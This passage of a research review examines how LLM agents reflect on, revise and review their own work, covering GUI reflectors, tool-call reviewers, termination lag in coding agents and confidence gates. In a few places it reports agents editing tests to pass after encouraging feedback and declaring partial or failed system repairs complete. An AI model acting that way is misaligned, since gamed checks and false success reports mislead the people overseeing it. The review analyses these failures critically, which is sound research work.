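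In a manual check of the judgments for one agent, GUI-Owl-32B, the new reflector was right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 percent for a conventional one. Each reflector's accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with the agent's success on five kinds of task.

The correlation doesn't show that better judgments caused the higher success. It is based on about ten points, two for each kind of task. Some tasks may also have simple screens that make both acting and judging easier. Or higher success could lead to better judgments, if the results of competent actions are easier to recognize.

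The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues replaced one reflector with another and left the rest of the system unchanged. With four models, average success rose by 5.9 points on Linux tasks and 5.0 on Windows tasks. But they didn't test the agent without a reflector, so the experiment can't show whether reflection itself helps.

The new reflector did fail on some tasks that had succeeded with the old one. These losses made up 3.3 percent of the Linux tasks that failed with at least one of the reflectors, while 12.7 percent failed with the old one and succeeded with the new one. On Windows the shares were 4.3 and 10.2 percent. These shares leave out tasks that succeeded both times, so they aren't harm rates. If they cover all four models, the average success rates imply that the new reflector lost roughly 5 percent of the old one's successes on Linux and 7 percent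 on Windows. Some of those tasks would have failed on a rerun with the old reflector anyway.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, included runs without a separate reflector. They first tested reflectors on 1,082 single actions from phone tasks, counting an action as valid if it worked and moved the task forward. Then they attached each reflector to two agents, GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, for 117 other phone tasks.

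| Reflector | Valid actions accepted | Invalid actions rejected | GUI-Owl's task success | MAI-UI's task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.4% | 95.1% | 42.7% | 29.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.5% | 94.5% | 39.3% | 29.9% |
| GUI-Reflection-8B | 84.8% | 29.2% | 39.3% | 29.1% |
| Q-Reflector | 86.8% | 76.1% | 46.2% | 35.9% |

GPT-5.2 falsely rejected almost half of the valid actions, yet GUI-Owl solved 16 more tasks with it as a reflector than without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GUI-Reflection-8B made nearly opposite kinds of errors but led to almost the same level of success. The most accurate reflector had the best results, but among the others, accuracy predicted results poorly.

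These unreliable judgments helped more than the accurate critic did in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, partly because both agents failed most tasks on their own. The feedback was also more specific. It included a description of what had gone wrong on the screen and an instruction not to repeat the same coordinates or text. That instruction could free an agent stuck repeating a useless swipe, and perhaps it would have helped at random moments too. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't report how many tasks the agents solved alone but failed with a reflector.

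### Reviewing tool calls before they run

A reviewer can check an agent's tool call before it has any effect. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure the causal effect of review rather than only a correlation. Each tool call an agent proposed had an even chance of going to a reviewer or running directly. Difficult calls were as likely to be reviewed as easy ones, so on average a difference in final success was an effect of the review.

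In one test, agents handled customers' orders for a simulated shop. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve an agent's tool call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. When the agent used GPT-5 nano, reviewing either look-up calls or calls that changed data raised task success. The effect was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for changing payments. When the agent used Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-up calls made almost no difference on average, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

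The effects varied more on simulated phone tasks. Reviewing calls that built a timestamp raised GPT-5 nano's score by 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 12.6. But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would probably exclude zero by chance.

The gains in the shop are good evidence that review during a task can help. They don't show that the agents used criticism well, because the reviewer could write the replacement call itself. Each estimate is also a net effect, so it doesn't show how many correct calls the reviewer spoiled.

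Sawarni and colleagues ran a third experiment with deliberately harmful feedback. After a failed attempt at a programming problem, a random half of the messages encouraged the agent to break the rules by editing the tests. These messages raised the violation rate by 3.3 points after the first failure and by 9.4 after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The intervals overlap, but the result gives reason to doubt that late interruptions are always safer than early ones.

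Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, tried to count the correct tool calls that review made wrong. GPT-4o proposed the calls, and a reviewer could send them back for revision before they ran. They report that review by o3-mini corrected 36.8 percent of the wrong responses and made 11.7 percent of the correct ones wrong. They present the ratio of these rates, about 3 to 1, as favourable.

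The reported ratio of recovery to harm wouldn't be favourable at the agent's baseline. GPT-4o got 90.9 percent of the ordinary calls right on its own, so review would need a ratio of 10 to 1 to break even. At the reported rates, review would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but accuracy rose to 91.8 percent. Elsewhere, Ta and colleagues define the rates as shares of all test cases, but review can't correct 36.8 percent of all cases when only about 9 percent were wrong. These figures therefore can't serve as recovery and harm rates. Ta and colleagues may have calculated them only for cases in which the reviewer objected.

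When the paper's reviewer rejected correct calls, it often called them incomplete because they contained no results, although the calls hadn't run yet. This led to needless rounds of revision in 23 percent of cases. Explicitly telling the reviewer to judge only the call itself reduced that to 8 percent. On longer customer-service tasks, review by GPT-4o raised average success from 48.7 to 55.8 percent, but the whole gain came from telecom tasks, and success on airline and retail tasks fell slightly.

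Other studies of tool calls don't show how often revision breaks correct calls. *ToolPRM* (2025) reports that asking two Qwen models to reflect on their calls brought only minor gains, but it doesn't report how many correct calls changed. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to diagnose and repair failed calls, but every item in their test set began with a broken call, so the test couldn't detect harm to correct ones. Their training set also consisted almost entirely of broken calls, which may encourage needless changes, although the training improved the models' results on a separate test of longer tasks.

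### Second actions that can't be undone

A simulator can restore an earlier state, but a sent email or a cleared payment can't be undone that way. Ta and colleagues give this as a reason to review calls before they run, using the example of an agent that deletes an alarm when it should have changed its time.

A reflector that judges an action afterwards can cause a different problem. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked on the character, and a small text cursor appeared beside it. The conventional reflector missed the cursor and judged that the click had failed. The agent clicked three more times, until the task failed. Repeated clicks on a character do no damage, but the same mistake with a "Send" or "Pay" button could send four messages or make four payments.

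In another of their examples, an agent filling in one cell of a spreadsheet accidentally deleted the contents of others. The conventional reflector checked only the intended cell and approved the edit. The new one detected the missing text, and the agent undid the change and tried again. Here the correction was necessary, and it worked because the program had an undo command.

None of these studies measures how often a needless second action does something irreversible. They score whether a task succeeded, so a duplicate payment would count as at most one failed task, the same as a wrong answer to a trivia question. Measuring this harm would require recording each repeated action, whether the first attempt had already worked, and what the repeat changed outside the agent's control. Guo and colleagues advise asking the user to confirm payments and deletions, since a wrong judgment could trigger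 them, but they didn't test that safeguard.

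## Records of what agents do after reaching a correct result

An agent that no critic interrupts still has to decide when its work is finished. Records of whole runs show how long agents keep working after they reach a correct result and how often they then lose it.

### Saving and testing every version

Cim and colleagues placed a small program between the agent and the model that drives it. Each time the agent contacts the model, the program first saves the current patch for later testing, without changing the agent's working files.

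Let $F$ be the first step at which the patch passes the benchmark's tests, and $S$ the step at which the agent stops. Cim and colleagues call $F$ the "time to first correct patch" and define

$$\text{termination lag} = S - F, \qquad \text{normalized termination lag} = \frac{S-F}{S}$$

An agent that makes a correct edit at step 10 and submits it at step 50 has a termination lag of 40 steps, or 80 percent of the run. It would have received the same score by submitting at step 10.

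They tested five models on three sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified covers Python projects, Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and Pro has harder, longer tasks. In the table, the lags are medians over successful runs, and the last three columns are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

| Model and tasks | Lag (steps) | Lag (share of run) | First edit already correct | Broke, then repaired | Broke, stayed broken |
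|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 | 35% | 82% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 66% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 | 60% | 70% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 48% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 | 36% | 80% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | – | – | 38% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 10 | 54% | – | – | – |

The lag doesn't seem to be specific to one agent framework (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). These runs used OpenHands. With mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder solved fewer of the Verified tasks, but its lag was still 37 percent of the run.

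In successful runs, agents spent most of the steps after their first correct patch checking and exploring. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took up 48 to 63 percent of these steps. Reading files, searching the code and reviewing their own changes took up another 15 to 29 percent. Further edits to the program made up 2 to 6 percent, except for Seed-OSS, at 19 percent.

Infrequent editing helps explain why most correct patches survived. On Verified, further edits made up 2 percent of Qwen3-Coder's roughly 16 steps, or about one edit in every three successful runs. Laguna made about three further edits per run on Multilingual, where 39 percent of its correct patches broke at least temporarily.

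Agents repaired more than half of the breaks in every setting. Some of the repaired breaks may have been edits in progress, since a two-step change can leave the program broken between steps, and the recording would count that as a break and a repair. The permanent losses are harder to explain this way, but they are few. Each task ran only once, and the percentages imply about 2 to 15 lost patches in each of the four Qwen3-Coder and Laguna settings.

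### Why the extra steps are not simply waste

In hindsight, a third to more than half of the steps in a typical successful run were unnecessary. But identifying them requires the hidden tests, which the agent can't access, and there is good reason to doubt its first edit. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was correct in only about 36 percent of all its runs. The rate was 82 percent among the Verified runs that reached a correct patch, but more than half of its runs never reached one.

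The published figures also make it possible to estimate what two other stopping rules would have scored.

| Model and tasks | Submit after the first edit | Actual score | Stop at the first correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 16% | 22% | 24% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 41% | 56% | 59% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 25% | 48% | 52% |

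Submitting after the first edit would have lowered scores by 6 to 23 points. Perfect stopping would have raised them by about 4 points at most, and no agent could do it without access to the hidden tests. Submitting after the first edit is also harsher than any sensible policy of stopping early, because a fix may need several edits. Even so, continuing to work clearly helped these agents, whose first edits were mostly wrong. It could do more harm than good for an agent whose first edits are nearly always right, for the same reason that a second pass is riskier when the baseline is high.

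Stopping at the first correct patch would mainly save computation, because each extra step calls the model again with a longer input. In the Qwen3-Coder and Laguna runs, the input grew by 28 to 78 percent between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

### Does passing the tests make a patch correct?

Fu and colleagues cite a finding by Wang, Pradel and Liu that 7.8 percent of SWE-bench patches count as correct even though they fail the developers' test suite. The termination lag therefore counts some useful later edits as excess. Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message, so a patch that seems to break may have changed from one acceptable fix to another.

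Testing every version also makes it more likely that a wrong patch will pass by luck. This is a smaller problem here than in the experiments that forced an answer after every line of a chain of thought, because agents produced on average only 1.3 to 3.6 distinct patches up to and including the first that passed.

### Agents that deleted the developers' own fix

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, the project developers' own fix. They ran seven models on the 500 Verified tasks with the SWE-Agent framework and examined 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions.

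In five of those runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the developers' fix and then destroyed it. All five patches passed the full tests when the researchers resubmitted them, so the agents almost certainly lost a correct answer. Five cases in 3,500 runs is very few, but most bugs can be fixed in more than one way, so counting only exact matches can miss other correct patches.

A looser search found 97 runs in which an edit shared more than half its tokens with the developers' fix before a later edit overwrote or corrupted it. These include the five exact matches and another 25 that a closer comparison rated as near matches. The 97 can't all count as lost fixes, because the researchers tested only the exact matches, and a patch with one reversed comparison sign can share nearly all its text with the correct one and still fail.

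Kim and colleagues group these 97 runs with 266 others as "coherence collapse", which covers 40 percent of the 914 failures. In the 266, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. Kim and colleagues describe these agents as having reached "correct code", but they mean the right place in the program, not a working fix, so the 40 percent does not measure how often agents ruined a correct result.

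Among these failures, agents were no more likely to have overwritten a near-correct edit in long runs than in short ones. This is evidence against the idea that agents lose good patches mainly because they forget earlier work in a long run. It also suggests that simply limiting the number of steps might not prevent the losses.

### Stopping too soon

Agents often stopped too soon when working on faults that Fu and colleagues set up in running business software. Ten models worked on 20 incidents, with an hour for each attempt. Once the agent declared the system repaired or ran out of time, the grader monitored the system for three minutes under simulated traffic.

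The agent carried out every action in the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of them still failed. In 340 of these failures, the only problem was that service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue was still clearing or a restart was still in progress when the agent declared success. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records or a backlog of work, that the agent hadn't cleaned up. Most of these systems didn't recover during the three minutes of grading, so a slightly longer wait would not have been enough.

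Another 329 of the 672 failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe these as agents undoing their own success. That description fits the 38 cases where an agent fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far. It fits less well for the largest group, the 145 cases where the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was "still unsafe", which seems more like a repair with the wrong setting than a good repair undone. The record lists the actions an agent took but doesn't show whether the result was ever correct.

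Agents also declared success after partial repairs. On the twelve incidents with more than one fault, 595 attempts made only part of the reference repair. The agents declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. In 325 of the 3,000 total attempts, agents ran out of time or steps without declaring success, and only 8 of those attempts had repaired the system.

A check can also pass because a fault is temporarily absent. Fu and colleagues modified one incident so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent tested the database just before the fault returned and reported that it had resolved the fault. Another test a few seconds later would probably have failed.

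These records make a good case for checking more before stopping, which doesn't have to mean editing more. Looking at the system again doesn't change it, so the direct risk to a correct result comes from further edits. (Checks can still cause harm indirectly, as when *Reflexion*'s faulty tests exposed working programs to a rewrite.)

### Breaking earlier work while adding something new

An agent can also break a correct result while working on something else. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models chains of 20 requests and started a new conversation for each request. The agent could see the code left by earlier requests but had no memory of writing it, and it received no test results. In 23 to 43 percent of attempts, depending on the model, work on a later request made a previously passing test fail. The test usually covered a request the agent had handled earlier.

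The agent was building something new, with no instruction to review its old work and no memory of why it had written the old code that way. These regressions are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent spoils a finished result by continuing to revise it. The totals also accumulate over many tasks, and would correspond to a 1 to 3 percent chance of a regression per request if every request carried the same independent risk.

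Only 14 to 33 percent of the failing tests in these chains later passed, whereas the agents that Cim and colleagues recorded repaired most of the patches they broke. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first includes tests that had never passed. But it makes sense that an agent would repair more breaks within one run, while it is still working on the task the patch was meant to solve.

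Regressions can be much more common in a single task when the new feature depends on shared code. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested agents on 199 tasks in a compiler for calculations with arrays of numbers. Most tasks involved adding a feature, and many required changing code that existing operations also used. Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests in 16 percent of tasks, down from 27 percent for Opus 4.6. Across seven agents, 44 to 65 percent of failed attempts included regressions.

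In 19 of its failures, an agent built on GPT-5.5 passed all the tests it had written for the new feature but broke at least one existing test. The existing tests were part of the project it was editing, so it could have run them before submitting.

### Do the extra changes cause the failures?

Fu and colleagues also compared how agents behaved after they had carried out the full reference repair.

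| Behaviour after the full repair | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

These figures don't show that an agent told to stop after two minutes would pass 72 percent of the time. An agent whose repair isn't working will see that the service is still failing and make more changes, so failure may be the cause of the longer run rather than its result. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same incident. On eleven of the twelve incidents with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes passed more often than those that took at least five. The average difference was 20 points. Harder incidents therefore can't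 be the whole explanation, but one attempt at an incident can still go worse than another, and some models may be both quicker and better at repairs.

The number of edits is just as hard to interpret. On *TensorBench*, an agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex made a median of 13 edits in failed attempts and 5 in successful ones, while one built on Claude Opus 4.7 made about the same number in both (10 and 11). Repeated editing may have harmed the first agent's work, or that agent may have had to edit more because it was failing.

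The saved patches are stronger evidence that stopping earlier would have kept a fix that the agent later lost. But they don't show why the agent made the damaging edit or whether a different instruction would have prevented it.

For *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arranged real changes from Python projects into sequences of three tasks. Agents attempted each task after the first twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had produced on the earlier tasks.

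On later tasks, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. On the first task, where both starting points were identical, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the lower rate on later tasks. In 68 percent of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier task. Agents starting from such code passed all the tests 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 23.7 percent when they attempted the same tasks from the developers' code.

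When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, agents no longer did worse starting from their own code than from the developers' code. After the researchers removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better from their own code, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 6.1. The harm therefore seems to come from failures that agents leave in the code, not from agent-written code being harder to work with. In one example, an agent handled a file's line breaks incorrectly and failed the first task. It reused the faulty logic in the second task and failed that too, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

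A similar experiment could test what makes agents lose correct patches. It would restart several copies of a run from its first correct patch and change only the instruction about when to stop.

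## Using confidence to decide whether to revise

Even without outside tests, an agent may have some indication of whether its answer is right. A gate uses that indication to decide whether to revise. After the model produces a first answer, the gate checks one or more signals from it and runs the revision only if they cross a threshold. Otherwise the system keeps the first answer and avoids the computation of a second pass. A rule that chooses between the two versions after the revision has more information, but it requires generating both every time.

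### Signals available before revision

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the probability a model assigns to each token as it writes. Zhang built gates that used the average and lowest token probabilities in the first answer and, for yes/no questions, the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The gates also used cruder signals, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a readable final answer. Token probabilities can mislead because a model may split probability between two phrasings of the same correct answer.

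Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, which works even when a commercial provider hides the probabilities. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had agents state a confidence between 0 and 1 with every action, along with a reason for any doubt. They warn that stated confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters. (This group works at Salesforce and doesn't include the Zhang who built the gates above.)

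A system can also ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of low confidence. This multiplies the computation, and it works poorly when a question has many right answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, asked GPT-4 for things like a year that is divisible by 5 but isn't a leap year. Disagreement among the samples marked about 41 percent of the correct answers as unconfident, compared with about 25 percent for the model's own assessment.

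Finally, researchers can train a separate predictor on answers already known to be right or wrong. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama models. These classifiers told correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones with up to 85 percent accuracy. GPT-4o had written the incorrect steps for the mathematics data, so those steps may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

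A model's internal activity may add only a little to simpler signals. Lee predicted which right answers Qwen3-4B would abandon under pushback, with an AUROC of 0.797 using only the probability of the chosen answer and 0.841 after adding internal activity.

### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

AUROC measures only whether a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, while calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

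An agent's confidence can separate successful runs from failed ones well and still be far from the actual success rate. On ALFWorld's simulated household chores, Zhang and colleagues reported that a standard agent's confidence at its last step had a high AUROC, 0.913, but an expected calibration error of 0.306, meaning that it differed from the actual success rate by about 31 percentage points on average.

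A gate that decides whether to revise can use uncalibrated confidence scores if someone sets its threshold using tasks with known answers, because only the ranking of the scores then matters. The scores must be calibrated if the gate treats them as probabilities.

### The decision rule

Let $q$ be the chance that the first answer is wrong, $r$ the recovery rate and $h$ the harm rate. Revision repairs the answer with probability $qr$ and ruins it with probability $(1-q)h$. Let $\lambda$ be the cost of losing a right answer relative to the cost of missing a repair, and let $k$ be the cost of the extra computing in the same units. Revision is worthwhile when

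$$q\,r > (1-q)\,h\,\lambda + k$$

Collecting the terms in $q$ gives the threshold:

$$q > \frac{\lambda h + k}{r + \lambda h}$$

With 40 percent recovery, 5 percent harm and free computing, the threshold depends on the relative cost of harm as follows.

| Cost of a lost right answer, relative to a missed repair | Revise if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 38.5% |
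| 10 | 55.6% |

The first threshold, 11.1 percent, is 100 percent minus the break-even baseline of 88.9 percent. A gate applies the earlier formula's test to each answer instead of to a whole set of tasks. Computing costs also raise the threshold. If a second pass costs 2 percent of what a repair is worth, the threshold rises from 11.1 to 15.6 percent.

It makes sense to weight a loss more heavily than a repair when the loss is hard to reverse, as when an agent changes a live system that was working. Zhang's formula accounts for both this weighting and the computing used, but his experiments weight repairs and losses equally and ignore computing.

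To see how much a gate can help, suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct before revision, and revising all 1,000 at these rates leaves 5 fewer correct. Suppose also that a signal divides the answers into a confident group with few errors and an unconfident group with many.

| Group | Answers | Wrong at the start | Repaired | Ruined | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 24 (3%) | 9.6 | 38.8 | −29.2 |
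| Unconfident | 200 | 76 (38%) | 30.4 | 6.2 | +24.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 40 | 45 | −5 |

Revising only the unconfident group produces a gain of 24 instead of a loss of 5, with a fifth as many revisions. But if losing a correct answer is five times as bad as missing a repair, even this group falls just short of the threshold for revision.

### Why finding an error isn't enough

The example assumes that recovery and harm rates are the same in both groups, but they usually won't be. A model may be unsure of an answer because the question is too hard for it, and then its second answer will probably be wrong too. An error predictor estimates $q$ but not $r$ or $h$.

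If revision amounts to an independent second attempt, then on any question a change from wrong to right is as likely as a change from right to wrong. Revising only the questions the model is likely to get wrong therefore doesn't improve accuracy, even if the decision is based on the model's exact chance of getting each question right. Choosing when to revise helps only if the choice also uses information about the particular answer, or if revision does better than a fresh attempt.

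High confidence also doesn't mean that a right answer would survive a challenge. Lee found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence, compared with 13.6 percent of all its right answers. This is a good reason for a gate to leave confident answers alone, but it also means that the harm rate can't be worked out from confidence.

A better approach is to predict the result of revising. One version of Zhang's software trains separate models to predict helpful and harmful flips. *CoRefine* (2026) instead trains a controller that uses changes in confidence over a solution to choose whether to accept the answer, re-examine the reasoning or try a different approach. The controller learns from attempts with known outcomes to predict which action is most likely to lead to a right answer, not whether the current answer is right. That prediction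 is closer to the decision a gate has to make, but the training data must include the results of revisions as well as an answer key.

### The If-or-Else prompt

In February 2024, Li and colleagues (not the Li who described the accuracy-correction paradox) proposed the "If-or-Else" prompt, an early attempt to use confidence in this way. It tells the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and to update it otherwise. The model judges its confidence and makes any revision in the same reply, so this isn't strictly a gate, and every question still needs a second call.

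Li and colleagues were motivated by a small experiment on 100 GSM8K questions. GPT-3.5 answered each question ten times, and they counted it as confident when its answers were consistent. They then told the model that its answer had problems and asked it to improve the answer.

| Group | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87 | 82.75% | 77.35% |
| Unconfident | 13 | 27.69% | 39.23% |
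| All | 100 | 75.60% | 72.40% |

The same revision request made confident answers worse and unconfident ones better. Revising only the answers to the 13 unconfident questions scored 77.09 percent, higher than revising everything or nothing. But avoiding the other 87 revisions required generating ten answers per question, which is a lot of computation for a gain of 1.5 points.

The single If-or-Else prompt takes much less compute. Li and colleagues tested it with four models on five sets of questions covering arithmetic, general knowledge, sports and letter puzzles. When the two answers differed, an optional third prompt had the model choose between them. The table shows average accuracy.

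| Model | No revision | "Find problems" | If-or-Else | If-or-Else, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Li and colleagues describe the improvement over no revision as consistent, but it appears on all the question sets only with the third prompt. Without that prompt, the newer GPT-3.5's score on the letter puzzles fell from 41.3 to 38.7 percent.

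With the If-or-Else prompt, the newer GPT-3.5 seems to have used its confidence to decide whether to revise, rather than just becoming more reluctant to change any answer. The reported flips on GSM8K imply that, compared with the fault-finding prompt, If-or-Else lowered the harm rate from 8.6 to 3.4 percent but the recovery rate only from 20.6 to 17.6 percent. Reluctance that ignored correctness would have cut both rates by about the same proportion, so the model could partly distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

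Part of the If-or-Else prompt's benefit probably came from its milder wording. When Li and colleagues added a request to find problems, the older GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 77.1 to 75.9 percent. Their main comparison is with a prompt that assumes the answer contains an error, so it can't separate the effect of mentioning confidence from the effect of dropping that assumption.

### Gates compared with never and always revising

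If a gate that chooses which answers to revise does better than leaving every answer unrevised, the whole gain may come from the revision. The gate must also do better than revising every answer to show that the selection itself helps. Zhang reports both comparisons for his trained gates.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
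| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The first row shows a gate working as intended. Revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by more than 8 points, but the gate let through 276 helpful flips and only 106 harmful ones, for a gain of 5 points. In the third row, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself, and the gate added 0.6 points.

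In the last row, accuracy did not change with the gate, whereas revising every answer raised it by almost 28 points. The revised score suggests that much of this gain may have come from the model shifting towards the more common answer. If so, the model's confidence in a particular answer might have been a poor predictor of whether revision would correct it.

Across all the settings with a gate result, selection beat both simple policies in 29 out of 78.

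| Task | Settings with a gate result | Gate beat never revising | Gate beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 15 | 5 |
| Corr2Cause | 25 | 15 | 5 |

Four of the five wins on GSM8K were by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or about one question in 1,319. Gating worked better on BoolQ, probably because revising every answer usually lowered accuracy there, so there was more harm to prevent. The typical BoolQ gate also avoided about 57 percent of the tokens that full revision would have generated.

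Zhang also tried gates that used only one kind of signal. On GSM8K and Corr2Cause, gates based only on the format of the first answer often did better than never revising, but they typically saved almost no tokens. They must have sent nearly every answer for revision, so most of their gain came from revising rather than from choosing which answers to revise.

Choosing among the three policies separately for each model and task can still lower accuracy. In ten of the 82 settings in Zhang's records, the policy chosen this way did worse than keeping the first answers. For the smaller DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama, the policy chosen on BoolQ was to revise everything, which lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 83.6 percent.

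He warns that all the gate results are exploratory. A gate should be tuned on one set of questions and tested on another, but this can't be confirmed for every result from the surviving records. Some earlier versions of the software searched for thresholds on the validation data they were given, which could make a gate look better than it would on new questions. This kind of leak would tend to hide failures, so the reported failures are easier to trust than the successes.

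### Gates inside longer reasoning and agent runs

Some systems use confidence to decide whether to revise while the model is still working. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) pauses a model when its token-level confidence falls below a set threshold, shows it the problem and its reasoning so far, and asks it to critique and correct that reasoning before continuing. *Believe Your Model* (2026) intervenes only when confidence falls sharply relative to a threshold that adapts during the solution, because too many interruptions could disrupt good reasoning.

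For agents, the Salesforce study has the most detailed results. If an agent's stated confidence in its next action is below a threshold (0.85 by default), the system withholds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider, citing the agent's own reason for doubt. The system then generates three alternatives, revises each up to three times if confidence stays low, and picks an action based on the agent's confidence in the alternatives and how consistent they are. The full version also keeps past confidence levels and doubts in the agent's memory.

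| Method | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Simple check at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection only when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| The same, with confidence kept in memory | 74.3% | 42.9% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop, and each benchmark had 140 tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that the full system corrected 14.3 percent of the standard agent's failures and lost 3.6 percent of its successes. Those percentages can't be shares of failures and successes, because success would then rise by only about 3 points. As shares of all 140 ALFWorld tasks, they are 20 repairs and 5 losses, which gives exactly the reported gain of 10.7 points. That makes the recovery rate about 39 percent of failures and the harm rate about 5.6 percent of successes. If each change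 were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4 percent of the time.

This is good evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence for the gate. The agent that checked every step got only a simple request to review its action, while the gated agent got several alternatives and a specific concern to address. Voting among samples without a gate produced more than half of the full system's gain on ALFWorld. A fair test of the gate would compare the gated agent with one that runs the same elaborate reflection at every step.

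The closest thing to that test is a comparison of confidence thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 made the agent check even trivial steps, which used much more computation but raised success only slightly. The extra reflection apparently didn't lower success, so the gate's main benefit in this range was saving computation.

*StepGuard* (2026), a web navigation system, is a clearer example of too much reflection. At its most sensitive settings, the agent reconsidered even when it was fairly confident, which added noise to correct reasoning and lowered its score. At the least sensitive setting, it rarely reconsidered when it should have, and its performance fell back towards that of an agent without the confidence gate.

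The Salesforce gate avoids two problems that hurt the critic in the experiments with interrupted agents. It acts before the proposed action takes effect, so there is nothing to undo, and it gives the agent a specific doubt to resolve instead of a general warning of failure. The agent's starting success rate on ALFWorld was also much higher, so the critic's losses can't be explained simply by the interruption of agents that were already good.

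### Confident mistakes and the limit on gains

Revising only unconfident answers leaves confident errors uncorrected. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, which treated inconsistent answers as unconfident, 15 of the 87 consistent answers were wrong, as were about 9 of the 13 inconsistent ones. Even if revision had corrected every inconsistent answer, about 60 percent of the errors would have remained.

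Reflection can raise an agent's confidence in a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce found that confidence often rose more after reflection in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, partly because successful runs usually started with high confidence that had less room to rise. But their system also keeps revising an alternative until the agent's stated confidence in it passes a threshold or the rounds run out, so the agent can end the revision by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

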